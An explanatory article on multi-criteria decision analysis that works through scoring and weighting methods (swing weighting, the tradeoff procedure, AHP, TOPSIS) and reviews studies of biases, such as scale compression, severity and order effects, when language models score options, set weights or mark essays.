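# Elicitation biases when language models score options and set weights in multi-criteria decisions

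## How options are scored and weighted against several criteria

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing between options when several things matter and no option does best on all of them. An analyst first lists the criteria, such as cost or fairness. People then score each option on each criterion, give each criterion a weight, and add up the weighted scores. British civil servants use the technique to shorten long lists of policy options. Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, describes a two-day workshop where international experts used it to rank types of dry food for the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency, so that regulators would know which to examine first.

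Some of the numbers in such an analysis are measured, but many are judgments made by a committee, an expert or, increasingly, a language model. Psychologists have studied the human judgments for decades. Morton and Fasolo's *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) is a good short guide to this research and sorts the findings by the step of the analysis they affect. A typical result, they note, is that people answer the same underlying question very differently when its context changes.

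### The additive value model

The usual rule for combining the numbers is the additive value model:

V(a) = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ(a)

Here a is an option, vⱼ(a) is its score on criterion j, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. Scores run from 0 to 100 and the weights sum to one, so the total V(a) also falls between 0 and 100.

Suppose a government department must choose between two policies. Option A achieves more for its cost, but Option B spreads the benefits more evenly.

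| | Cost-effectiveness | Fairness | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Option B | 50 | 72 | 61 |

With a weight of 0.5 on each criterion, A gets 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 and B gets 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 72 = 61, so B wins by one point. The two options tie when cost-effectiveness has a weight of about 0.516, and A wins above that. At 0.55, A gets 62 and B gets 59.9.

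The example is deliberately close, but changing the weights can reverse larger leads too. The UK government's guidance for its analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), works through a case with four criteria in which the top option leads the runner-up by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others by five percentage points each, puts the runner-up ahead by 83 to 82.5.

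Adding scores makes sense only if they express strength of preference. Morton (2017) explains in *Multiattribute value elicitation* that if two options lie 40 points apart on a criterion and two others lie 20 points apart, the first gap should matter to the person twice as much as the second. A score of 0 marks the bottom of the scale and need not mean that an option is worthless, so only differences between totals are meaningful, and a total of 60 is not "twice as good" as a total of 30.

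The model also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, at a rate that stays the same whatever the other scores are. This assumption can fail. Morton gives the example of a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but cares much less about the pool if there is a park. Scoring the two separately would count the same benefit twice, so the remedy is to merge them into one criterion, access to exercise. Sometimes values should be multiplied instead of added. Health economists multiply length of life by its quality, because an extension of life that lasts no time has no value, however good the person's health would have been. A participant who will not give a judgment because "it depends" on another criterion is a practical warning sign of such a problem, according to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis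 (MCDA)* (2024), written for the British civil service.

### Obtaining the scores

The simplest method is direct rating. The person gives 0 to the worst option on a criterion and 100 to the best, then places the others in between. Alternatively, the analyst ties 0 and 100 to fixed levels of performance before anyone looks at the options. The example of A and B needs fixed levels because, if the two policies set the ends of the scale, one would score 0 and the other 100 on each criterion.

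Good practice is to break the rating into smaller questions. In Morton's example, a house buyer's home moves overnight from the outermost zone of a city to the centre. The buyer is then asked how happy a move from the outermost zone to the middle zone would make them, as a fraction of their happiness with the move to the centre. An answer of two thirds gives the middle zone a score of 67. The analyst can check this answer by asking whether the move from the outermost to the middle zone feels twice as good as the move from the middle zone to the centre.

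For a quantity such as price, the analyst can plot the score as a curve. The buyer looks for a price such that a fall from £220,000 to that price is worth as much as a further fall to £120,000. If the answer is £180,000, that price scores 50. This buyer values the first £40,000 of savings as highly as the next £60,000, whereas a straight line between the two ends would give £180,000 a score of 40.

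A weakness of direct rating, whether by a human or a machine, is that it mixes how well an option performs with how much that performance should matter. The Government Analysis Function warns that participants can end up with little shared understanding of what their scores are based on. Recording performance and value separately lets a reviewer see which of the two a disputed score reflects.

### What a weight means

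An option at the worst level on every criterion has a total of 0. Improving it from the worst level to the best on criterion j alone raises its total to 100 × wⱼ. The weight wⱼ is therefore the value of that improvement as a share of the value of going from worst to best on every criterion.

A weight therefore has no meaning without the worst and best levels it refers to. In the example, equal weights mean that going from the worst to the best level of cost-effectiveness is worth exactly as much as going from the worst to the best level of fairness. Giving fairness a weight of 0.5 treats it as much more important if its worst level is a slightly uneven spread of benefits than if that level leaves a whole region with nothing.

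A criterion should get a smaller weight when the gap between the worst and best options on it is narrower. The UK guidance for analysts illustrates this with the choice of a family car. If every car on the list is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to separate them. Most buyers would still call safety very important, since a general feeling of importance does not shrink with the gap.

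People often set weights by asking which criterion is more important. Montibeller calls this the most common mistake in obtaining weights. Morton and Fasolo regard such questions as meaningless, refuse to answer them, and are baffled that other people can. For example, the question "Which matters more, saving money or saving lives?" has no answer until someone specifies how much money and how many lives.

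Some analysts believe that importance ratings come close to properly constructed weights if the two ends of every scale represent "neutral" and "good" performance in an absolute sense. Morton and Fasolo report this claim but knew of no direct test of it. Even if it is right, it justifies asking about importance only when someone has defined the scales that way, and a bare list of criteria includes no such definition.

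### Obtaining the weights

Swing weighting asks people to value the change from the worst to the best level of each criterion. Morton gives the example of a buyer whose house is worst on every criterion. It costs £220,000, lies in the outermost zone, has no character and measures 500 square feet. The buyer can improve one criterion at a time, and chooses the lower price first, then the central location, the extra space and the character. The buyer then states how much each improvement is worth as a fraction of the first, say 1, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing each by their sum, 2.65, gives weights of 0.38, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11. Montibeller used the same approach with the food experts, who compared imaginary food types that were each at the highest level of one impact and the lowest level of the rest.

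In SMART, the simple multi-attribute rating technique, the person starts with the least important criterion and rates the others upwards from there. In principle, starting with the most important criterion and working down should give the same weights.

The tradeoff procedure infers weights from comparisons instead of asking for them directly. The buyer compares a cheap, small house (£120,000, 500 square feet) with an expensive, large one (£220,000, 700 square feet), with all other criteria at their worst level, and prefers the cheap one. The analyst then raises the price of the small house until the buyer likes both equally. Suppose this happens at £180,000, which scores 50 for price, and the large house scores 100 for size. Then 50 × w(price) = 100 × w(size), so size has half the weight of price. With n criteria, n − 1 such comparisons and the rule that weights sum to one determine all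 the weights. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) sets out the steps in full. The questions are hard, but each answer is a price or a size, which the person can picture.

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, uses pairwise comparisons. The person rates how much more important one criterion is than another on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). In a worked example from Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, the first criterion is 3 times as important as the second and 5 times as important as the third, while the second is 4 times as important as the third. These ratings are not fully consistent, because 3 × 4 would make the first criterion 12 times as important as the third, which is also above the scale's maximum of 9.

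AHP finds compromise weights by arranging the answers in a square table, or matrix, and taking its principal eigenvector, the set of numbers that the matrix only scales up when it multiplies them. Here the weights are 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09. The scaling factor is 3.086, compared with exactly 3 for perfectly consistent answers about three criteria. Saaty's consistency ratio compares the excess over 3 with the excess that random answers produce. The ratio here is about 0.07, below the usual limit of 0.1, so the analyst would accept the answers.

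A good consistency ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another. Wang and Rangaiah point out that AHP can produce weights before anyone has seen how the options perform. Its questions therefore don't include the worst and best levels on each criterion, so the objection to importance questions applies to it in full. Decision analysts also criticise AHP because adding or removing an option can reverse the order of two others.

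The best-worst method needs fewer pairwise comparisons than AHP. The person picks the most and least important criteria, then compares the most important with each of the others and each of the others with the least important. For eight criteria, that takes 13 comparisons instead of 28. An optimisation then finds the weights that fit the answers most closely. Sun and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the importance ratings with the indifference questions of the tradeoff procedure, so that the weights again take account of each criterion's worst and best levels.

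### Showing a bias when nobody knows the true weight

Sun and colleagues distinguish estimation tasks from valuation tasks. An estimate of a river's length can be checked against a map, but there is nothing to look up when someone weights fairness against cost. Many analysts doubt that people have a finished weight in mind before the questions begin. Montibeller writes that preferences are "constructed instead of discovered", so it may seem odd to call any weight biased.

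Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, define a cognitive bias as a systematic gap between a person's answer and the correct answer given by a formal rule. For weights, the rule rarely determines a single correct answer, but it does determine how the answer should change when the question changes. An experimenter can therefore test for bias by changing the question and comparing the answers. One way is to change something that should not affect the weights, such as the number from which the person starts, and check whether they stay the same. The experimenter can also change something that should alter the weights by a known amount, such as the gap between the worst and best levels, and check whether they change by that amount.

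Nobody can call a person wrong for giving fairness a weight of 0.5. But suppose the same person gives a total of 0.6 when the list splits fairness into fairness between regions and fairness between income groups, and the two items together cover exactly what "fairness" covered before. Then 0.5 and 0.6 cannot both be that person's weight for fairness. In the example of A and B, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would widen B's lead from 1 point to about 7.

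Such a test shows that at least one of the two answers is off, but not which one. One person's answers also vary from day to day, so an experimenter needs many people or many repetitions to separate a consistent shift from noise. A change in wording can also add information. For example, a person who had forgotten about income groups has a good reason to give fairness more weight after seeing them listed. Both versions of the question therefore have to convey the same facts, or the shift may come from learning. Tests with a change of known size are more informative because they show the direction and size of the error.

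Researchers can also compare whole weighting methods. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight criteria for nuclear waste sites using four methods, including swing weighting and the tradeoff procedure. The researchers tested how consistent each person's answers were within a method, how well the methods agreed with each other, and how well their results matched an outside standard. Agreement between methods gives some reassurance about the weights, but two methods may agree because they share an error.

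This research highlights four distortions, all of which Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class as hard to correct with logic or training. Scale compression leaves scores closer together than the real differences between the options warrant. Anchoring pulls a judgment towards a number the person saw or used first. Splitting bias changes a criterion's total weight, usually upwards, when someone divides it into sub-criteria. The closely related equalising bias draws all the weights towards equality. Range insensitivity means that weights change too little when the gap between a criterion's worst and best levels changes.

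## Where language models supply the scores and the weights

A language model can do three jobs in a multi-criteria analysis. It can score the options, for example by rating how evenly each policy spreads its benefits. It can supply the weights in place of an expert or official. It can also interview a person and work out that person's weights from the answers.

Mistakes mean something different in each job. Scores depend partly on facts, such as how much a ban on petrol leaf blowers cuts emissions, so a reviewer can check some of them. Weights express priorities, and when a model supplies them it is often unclear whose priorities they are. A model that interviews someone should add no priorities of its own. Its mistakes come from how it asks, for instance if it suggests a number and the person stays close to it.

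The studies below test scoring and weighting. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) describes LISTEN, a system by Jovine and colleagues (2026) that comes close to interviewing. In one version, a model turns an ordinary-language description of someone's priorities into weights and revises the weights over several rounds. In another, it picks winners from batches of options without any weights. As described there, neither version includes swing or tradeoff questions for the person. A good test of a model as interviewer would compare the weights it obtains from people with those a trained analyst obtains from the same people.

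### From scores to a ranking of climate policies

In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) asked whether GPT-4 could write the first draft of a policy analysis for local governments. They chose 13 policies that American towns and counties consider, from green roofs to congestion charges. Their 11 criteria were climate mitigation (cutting emissions), adaptation (coping with a changing climate) and nine aspects of quality of life, such as health, aesthetics and moral considerations.

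A separate prompt for each pair of policy and criterion described both and asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 10, how well the policy could do on that criterion. The model listed strengths and weaknesses before it gave a number. It rated the leaf-blower ban 6 for adaptation, because cleaner air makes a community more resilient, and 4 to 5 for mitigation, because leaf blowers are a minor source of emissions. In the mitigation reply, GPT-4 also defined its own scale, from "negligible impact" at 1 to "transformative climate mitigation" at 10. It did not define one for adaptation, so the two ratings may not be comparable.

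The researchers then ranked the policies with TOPSIS, the "technique for order preference by similarity to ideal solution". TOPSIS first puts the criteria on a common scale. It then constructs two imaginary policies. One has the best score on the list for every criterion, and the other has the worst. If a real policy lies at distance d⁺ from the best and d⁻ from the worst, its closeness to the ideal is

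C = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)

which runs from 0 to 1. The policy with the highest closeness ranks first.

The published results using only mitigation and adaptation are consistent with rescaling each criterion so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Mitigation scores range from 4 to 10 and adaptation scores from 4 to 9, so the leaf-blower ban's scores of 4.5 and 6 become 0.08 and 0.40. The ban is then 1.10 from the ideal and 0.41 from the worst, which gives a closeness of 0.41 / (1.10 + 0.41) = 0.27. Nature-based solutions such as wetlands, with scores of 9 and 8, rank first with a closeness of 0.82.

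The paper's table of scores lists 9 and 5 for the leaf-blower ban, but the model's replies gave 4.5 and 6. The table's figures would have produced a closeness of about 0.5, so apparently the ranking used the figures from the replies and the error is in the printed table. Such errors are a good reason to keep every reply, as the researchers did.

Bina and colleagues weighted all 11 criteria equally, so GPT-4 supplied no weights. This choice affected the ranking of electric vehicles for the municipal fleet, which came second on the two climate criteria alone but seventh on all 11, where quality of life has nine elevenths of the weight. Rescaling the scores may also have affected the results. Moral scores in the printed table range only from 8 to 10, while aesthetic scores range from 2.5 to 9. If TOPSIS stretched both ranges to the same length, a two-point difference in moral scores counted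 about as much as a 6.5-point difference in aesthetic scores.

For comparison, members of the research group, mostly students, scored 21 policies on the nine quality-of-life criteria. They had read background material but were not experts. When TOPSIS ranks the policies on these nine criteria, GPT-4's scores and the human scores produce the same top four in the same order. Across the 11 policies in both rankings, the rank correlation is 0.63, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Among the seven policies below the top four, the correlation is −0.46, so those ranked higher with one set of scores tend to rank lower with the other. Food rescue programmes, which pass on surplus food, rank last of the 11 with GPT-4's scores and fifth with the human scores.

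Bina and colleagues describe their results as rough agreement and recommend using the model's scores as a starting point for debate. That seems fair for finding the strongest policies, but the scores would be much less help to a council deciding which of the weaker ones to drop.

### Model weights beside expert weights

In *Large language models as virtual experts* (Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues, 2026), six models and ten regional experts used AHP to weight 14 criteria for siting solar power plants, including terrain, environmental constraints and access to infrastructure. With the best settings, the models' weights had a correlation of 0.838 with the experts' consensus, which approaches the usual agreement between experts. Prompts that asked for the view of an expert panel worked better than those that asked for step-by-step reasoning or gave minimal context. Compared with the experts,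 the models gave too little weight to terrain and too much to infrastructure.

The 0.838 applies to the best settings, so anyone who picks a model and a prompt without checking them against an expert panel should expect a lower correlation. A correlation also cannot detect equalising bias. Suppose experts give four criteria weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model gives 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model's weights are 60% closer to equality.

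The type of prompt can affect the weights more than the expert the model is asked to imitate. Deniz (2026), in *LLMs-Based Weighting for MCDM*, asked ChatGPT to weight the six criteria of the World Bank's Logistics Performance Index, which compares countries on matters such as customs, infrastructure and timeliness. ChatGPT answered as either a supply chain director or an academic. Some prompts only asked for weights, while others included a published set of weights as an example or led the model through steps such as naming the most and least important criteria. As an academic, ChatGPT gave infrastructure a weight of 0.20 with the plain prompt and 0.08 with the step-by-step prompt.

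Deniz had no expert panel but lists weights from earlier studies, including one that used AHP. When ChatGPT answered plainly as an academic, its weights had a correlation of 0.87 with the AHP weights, but when it answered step by step, the correlation was −0.54. Chance may explain part of this gap, since there are only six criteria and one set of weights per prompt. Still, a researcher who had tried only one prompt would have reported either a close match or a reversal, depending on which prompt they used.

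When the prompt contained example weights, the model in the academic role returned weights within 0.02 of the example on every criterion. A match with published weights is therefore poor evidence of expertise if the prompt included those weights.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the task, can raise agreement much further. In *One for All* (Wang, Zhang and Mu, 2025), models sorted cases into categories such as "good" and "poor" in three tasks covering supplier evaluation, customer satisfaction and air quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet were right about 60% of the time with only a task description, and about 70% with examples or step-by-step reasoning. Small open models reached about 95% after fine-tuning, though current models may do as well without it. The figures measure agreement on categories, not weights. In the supplier task, the correct categories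 appear to come from an AHP calculation, so a model that reproduces them has learned that calculation's weights, whether or not those weights are sound.

Agreement on final decisions is even weaker evidence. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had models and law students answer legal questions with AHP. When a single prompt told GPT-4o mini to carry out the whole procedure, it agreed with the students' decisions 80.0% of the time. A team of agents, each handling part of the task, agreed 69.3% of the time. But the team scored higher against the official answers of the underlying legal benchmark, with 81.7% compared with 78.3% for the single prompt and 73.3% without AHP.

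Very different weights can lead to the same decision. In the earlier example of Options A and B, B scores higher at any weight on cost-effectiveness from 0 to 0.51, so a model that sets the weight at 0.1 and an expert who sets it at 0.5 would both choose B.

### Weights that shift with discussion and order

Boresta and colleagues tested how stable a model's own weights are, since they had no human weights to compare them with. In their first experiment, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, played three roles in an outpatient clinic: intake, the doctor and the scheduler. Each role rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. At first, in all 12 comparisons, each role gave its own main concern a larger share of the weight than the other two roles did.

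The three agents then saw one another's scores and revised their own over three rounds. After this, the expected difference was still clear in only 3 of the 12 comparisons and was reversed in 6. When the agents also exchanged arguments, it was still clear in 1 and reversed in 3. These exchanges also weakened the agents' response to the clinic's situation. A rise of 25 to 40 minutes in the average wait initially raised the importance of waiting by 0.59 points, but by only 0.29 after the agents exchanged scores and 0.19 after they exchanged arguments. Simple averaging necessarily kept the order of the roles. Someone who sets up a panel of agents to represent different interests may therefore do better to average their first answers than to let them debate.

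The second experiment inferred weights from choices. Models in the role of a patient, a physician or an operations manager chose between two ways of running an emergency department. One had shorter waits, and the other kept a minor injuries unit open for fewer hours. Each pair appeared in both orders. Qwen3.5-9B chose the same option both times in only 19% to 26% of pairs, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B in 29% to 61%. For the 9B model, a rule that always predicted the first option was correct 86% to 90% of the time, and adding the waiting times and opening hours did not improve its accuracy.

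A formula can still extract a weight from such answers. For the 27B model as operations manager, the weight on waiting time was 0.64, so cutting the average wait by 15 minutes is worth about 1.8 times as much as saving 63 opening hours a week. The outcomes did help to predict the model's choices in this case, but they clearly did so in only two of the six combinations of model and role. These are small models that run on local machines, so the largest current models may be steadier.

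### What consistency and agreement leave open

AHP's consistency ratio can't show whether a model's weights are correct, because any set of weights can pass it. Suppose a person's real priorities make one criterion nine times as important as each of two others, which are equally important. The correct weights are 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. If the person answers 3 instead of 9 in both comparisons, the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The consistency ratio is exactly 0 in both cases, because each set of answers is internally consistent.

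Pairwise comparisons can get a good consistency ratio just by applying a fixed pattern to a ranking, as the supplier task of Wang and colleagues shows. Its four main criteria have weights of 56.50%, 26.22%, 11.75% and 5.53%, and so do four shipping modes. AHP produces these weights whenever someone ranks four items and answers 3 for neighbours in the ranking, 5 for items two places apart and 7 for the first against the last. The consistency ratio is then about 0.04, well below the limit of 0.1, whatever the items are.

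Software can also enforce consistency. *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents to compare the criteria and an optimiser to adjust their answers until they are consistent. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, all of the system's comparison tables passed the 0.1 limit. None of the tables from a rival method, in which agents debated without an optimiser, passed. The system's average consistency ratio (lower is better) was 0.014 with the small model and 0.033 with the much stronger GPT-5.2. A weak model does not have sounder priorities than a strong one, so the ratio mainly reflects the optimiser's adjustments.

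In one task, GPT-5.2 ranked 20 hotels for families. The debate method had the best average consistency ratio, 0.011, but the least accurate ranking. It scored 0.912 on a measure of the top five places, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.950 for a single model and 0.974 for Doc2AHP. Consistency may still help a little, since in another experiment on this task Doc2AHP scored 0.993 with the optimiser and 0.977 without it. But Doc2AHP's score varied by at least as much between the two experiments, from 0.974 to 0.993, so the optimiser's apparent benefit may be noise.

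Human answers often fail the test too. Han and colleagues discarded 12 of their 20 sets of student annotations because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent. This filtering removes careless answers but keeps those from anyone who makes the same mistake throughout.

Agreement with experts has a similar limit. Averaging ten experts' judgments reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share, and a model trained on such experts' writing may well repeat the shared errors. For example, slope should get little weight if all the candidate sites for a solar plant are nearly flat. An expert and a model that both judge slope by its general importance will agree on a weight that is too high. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. The models in the solar study gave terrain less weight than the experts did, but the comparison cannot show whose weight was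 more accurate.

A further problem is that at least half of the prompts left out the worst and best levels that give a weight its meaning.

| Study | What the model had to do | Did the prompt state the worst and best levels? |
|---|---|---|
| Bina and colleagues | Rate policies from 1 to 10 | No |
| Memduhoğlu and colleagues | Weight 14 criteria with AHP | The abstract does not mention it |
| Deniz | Divide a total weight of 1 among six criteria | No |
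| Wang and colleagues | Sort cases into categories | The description of the method does not mention it |
| Han and colleagues | Compare criteria in pairs from 1 to 9 | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Compare criteria in pairs, using documents | The description of the method does not mention it |
| Boresta and colleagues, outpatient clinic | Rate importance from 1 to 9 | No; the researchers chose the scales separately |
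| Boresta and colleagues, emergency department | Choose between two arrangements | Yes: 85 to 100 minutes and 21 to 84 hours a week |

The emergency department prompts included the information needed to set a meaningful weight, but the order of the options still determined most of the choices.

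## Compressed and shifted scores

People tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale. An examiner who marks essays out of 10 may give the worst a 4 and the best a 7. As Sunkavalli notes in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), researchers have documented this central tendency in human markers for decades. They have also documented severity and leniency, where a marker scores everything too low or too high, and halo, where one overall impression affects every sub-score.

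A rater who is unsure has a good reason to stay near the middle. Suppose the true scores on a criterion vary around an average of m with variance σ², and the rater's impression x of an option contains a random error with variance τ². If both follow bell curves, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

m + c(x − m), where c = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

If the errors vary as much as the true scores, c is 0.5, so on a criterion with an average of 50, a rater whose impression is 90 should answer 70. Some raters also have reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as saving the top mark in case something better comes along, or avoiding extreme marks because they are harder to defend.

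### How compression changes the weights

Whatever its cause, scale compression in its simplest form is

v′ = m + c(v − m)

with c below 1. Here v is the true score, v′ is the score the judge gives, and m is the point towards which the scores move. The factor c is the share of each difference that survives. Severity is a constant shift, v′ = v − s, where s is negative for a lenient judge.

Suppose a judge has its own values of c, m and s for each criterion j. The total for option a becomes

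V′(a) = Σⱼ wⱼ[mⱼ + cⱼ(vⱼ(a) − mⱼ) − sⱼ] = K + Σⱼ (wⱼcⱼ)vⱼ(a)

K is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the ranking. The options rank as they would with the true scores and a weight of wⱼcⱼ on each criterion. Compression can therefore change the ranking only when it differs between criteria, because equal compression multiplies every weight by the same number. When it differs, the criteria with the lowest c lose influence relative to the others.

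In the earlier example, Option A scores 80 for cost-effectiveness and 40 for fairness, Option B scores 50 and 72, and both criteria have a weight of 0.5. Suppose a judge compresses the fairness scores by halving their distance from 50, so 40 becomes 45 and 72 becomes 61.

| Scores used | Option A | Option B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 60 | 61 | B wins by 1 |
| Fairness compressed by half | 62.5 | 55.5 | A wins by 7 |
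| Both criteria compressed by half | 55 | 55.5 | B wins by 0.5 |

With only fairness compressed, the effective weights are 0.5 and 0.25, or two thirds and one third after normalization. The official weights are still 0.5 and 0.5, so checking them won't reveal the change. Much milder compression would also reverse the result. A leads by 30 points on cost-effectiveness and B leads by 32 on fairness, so A wins whenever c for fairness is below 30/32, or about 0.94.

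Compressing both criteria leaves B ahead but halves its lead. If the judge's answers still vary at random by the same amount, that variation is more likely to put the wrong option first.

Severity cancels out of the ranking only if it shifts every option's score by the same amount. It matters when different judges score different options, or when an option must reach a minimum score. It also matters when the analyst multiplies scores instead of adding them, because lowering a score from 20 to 10 halves the product, while lowering one from 80 to 70 reduces it by an eighth.

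Unequal compression is sometimes justified. Suppose a judge has good information about costs but little about fairness, and shrinks its fairness scores by exactly as much as its uncertainty justifies. Each score is then an expected value, and adding the scores with the original weights gives each option's expected total. Fairness has less influence because the judge has less information about it. The ranking suffers only if the judge compresses more or less than its accuracy justifies. An analyst can check this by averaging the experts' scores for all the options that the judge scored at about 70. If that average is also 70, the compression is justified, but if it is 80, the judge compressed the scores too much.

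### What rescaling repairs

One remedy is to stretch each criterion's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. If compression and severity follow the formulas above, this removes both completely, whatever the values of c, m and s.

Stretching also magnifies noise. Suppose c is 0.2, so that true scores from 0 to 100 come out between 40 and 60, and the judge's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. Restoring the full range multiplies both the differences between scores and the noise by five, so the standard deviation rises to 15 points. The ranking of options on that criterion stays as reliable as before, but with a weight of 0.5, the criterion now adds 7.5 points of noise to the total instead of 1.5.

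A narrow range of scores can also be correct. If five policies are equally fair and a judge's random variation gives them 62, 63, 64, 64 and 65, stretching the scores to fill a 0–100 scale turns them into 0, 33, 67, 67 and 100. In the study by Bina and colleagues, GPT-4's moral scores may have fallen in a narrow range because the policies really were that similar, or because GPT-4 compressed the differences.

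Reference cases avoid part of this problem. The analyst describes two imaginary options, one at the worst level of the criterion and one at the best, and has the judge score both. If they get 30 and 80, a real option that scores 55 is halfway between them, so the analyst rescales it to 50 out of 100. The result no longer depends on which options are on the list. The prompt should not reveal which reference case is which, since a judge given the label "worst possible level" may answer 0 without assessing the case. Scoring each option in a separate prompt is also safer, because scores can change with the other items in a batch.

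Some systems instead fit the weights to data. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) describes one that uses a language model only as a scorer, and warns that such scores are often skewed and compressed. In principle, fitting can correct for compression. If reliable overall values exist for past cases and the scores contain no noise, the best-fitting coefficient for criterion j is wⱼ/cⱼ, which cancels the compression exactly. The coefficients then can't be read as priorities, because a large one may only mean that the scorer used a narrow range. This correction is also hard to apply to policy choices, because they rarely come with reliable overall values.

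### Severity in LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that rates texts, answers or options, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). Sunkavalli tested 12 LLM judges as exam markers on 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with five criteria worth up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 were English essays from four sets, each marked independently by two trained raters. Each judge marked each essay three times, but one became unavailable before the English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

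The models' average marks on the Portuguese essays ranged from 30 points above the human reference (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6), a spread of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, or about 22 on a 100-point scale. The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays and may not match the official standard, but this does not affect the spread between models.

On the English essays, the two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the mark range, while the judges' averages covered 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will tend to spread out more than two people, but on a measure that accounts for the difference in number, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

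Correlation, the usual measure of a judge's quality, cannot detect severity, because adding a constant to every mark leaves the correlation unchanged. On the Portuguese essays, the marks from all 12 judges correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, although some judges were far harsher than others.

Scoring too harshly or too leniently can be harmless when only the ranking matters. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), a language model rated search results on four criteria and gave higher relevance scores than people did. It was about equally lenient toward all the search systems being compared, so its scores put them in almost the same order as the human scores did.

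A change of model version in the middle of an analysis is more dangerous. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the average mark shifted by more than chance would explain. On a 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 gave 45 points more than Sonnet 4, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite. If a department scored Option A before a 133-point shift and Option B after it, the change would equal 13 points out of 100, far more than B's one-point lead, so the department should score all options again with one version. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

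*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared human ratings with those of three language models and two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On six of seven sets of graded ratings, all three language models gave lower average scores than people did. The gap was largest for essays by English learners, where people put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels and none of the three language models put more than 4.2% there.

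The grammar levels for these essays differ only in how they describe the number of errors, with words such as "many", "some" and "minimal". Trained raters know what learners' essays usually look like, so they can judge how many errors count as "many" for a learner. A model with only the written levels may compare the essays with fluent English. Rao and Callison-Burch arrived at this explanation after seeing the scoring errors and did not test it. Perplexity's Decider, a decision model, came close to the human raters with the same text, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

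Averaging the scores of several judges does not remove a bias they all share. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel of judges whose median score was clearly more accurate than the best single judge's.

### Evidence of compression

Testing for compression is harder than testing for severity because regression to the mean can look like compression. Human marks contain random errors, so many of the highest marks are too high and many of the lowest are too low. A second marker will, on average, rate the top essays lower and the bottom essays higher. An accurate judge will do the same, and will therefore seem to compress the scores.

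Sunkavalli's results for the Portuguese essays may partly reflect this. The judges averaged 62 points above the human mark on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. Each essay had only one human mark, so the data are not enough to distinguish compression by the judges from chance error in the human marks.

The English essays allow a better test because each has two independent marks. Sunkavalli sorted them by the first rater's mark and measured how far each judge's mark lay above or below the second rater's. An essay that the first rater marked too high by chance was no more likely than any other to be marked too high by the second. If a judge's marks still fall further below the second rater's as the essays get better, chance cannot explain the widening gap. As a control, Sunkavalli ran the same comparison between the two human raters.

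On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges still showed compression under this check, while the human control showed a trend in the opposite direction. Compression was absent on another set and reversed on the last, a set of long narratives, where the typical judge spread the marks more widely than the human raters did. The check rules out regression to the mean as an explanation, but it does not rule out that judges sensibly shrink their scores to allow for their own uncertainty. Still, the results show that c can differ greatly between tasks and can exceed 1, so an analyst cannot measure it on one task and assume the same value on another.

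*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), by Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, found a similar pattern at the ends of a scale. Models scored 597 drawings from a test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Scores ran from 0, for a drawing unrecognisable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one, with about 100 drawings at each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. It gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5, and a 5 to only 22. Models from Google and Anthropic showed the same pattern more strongly.

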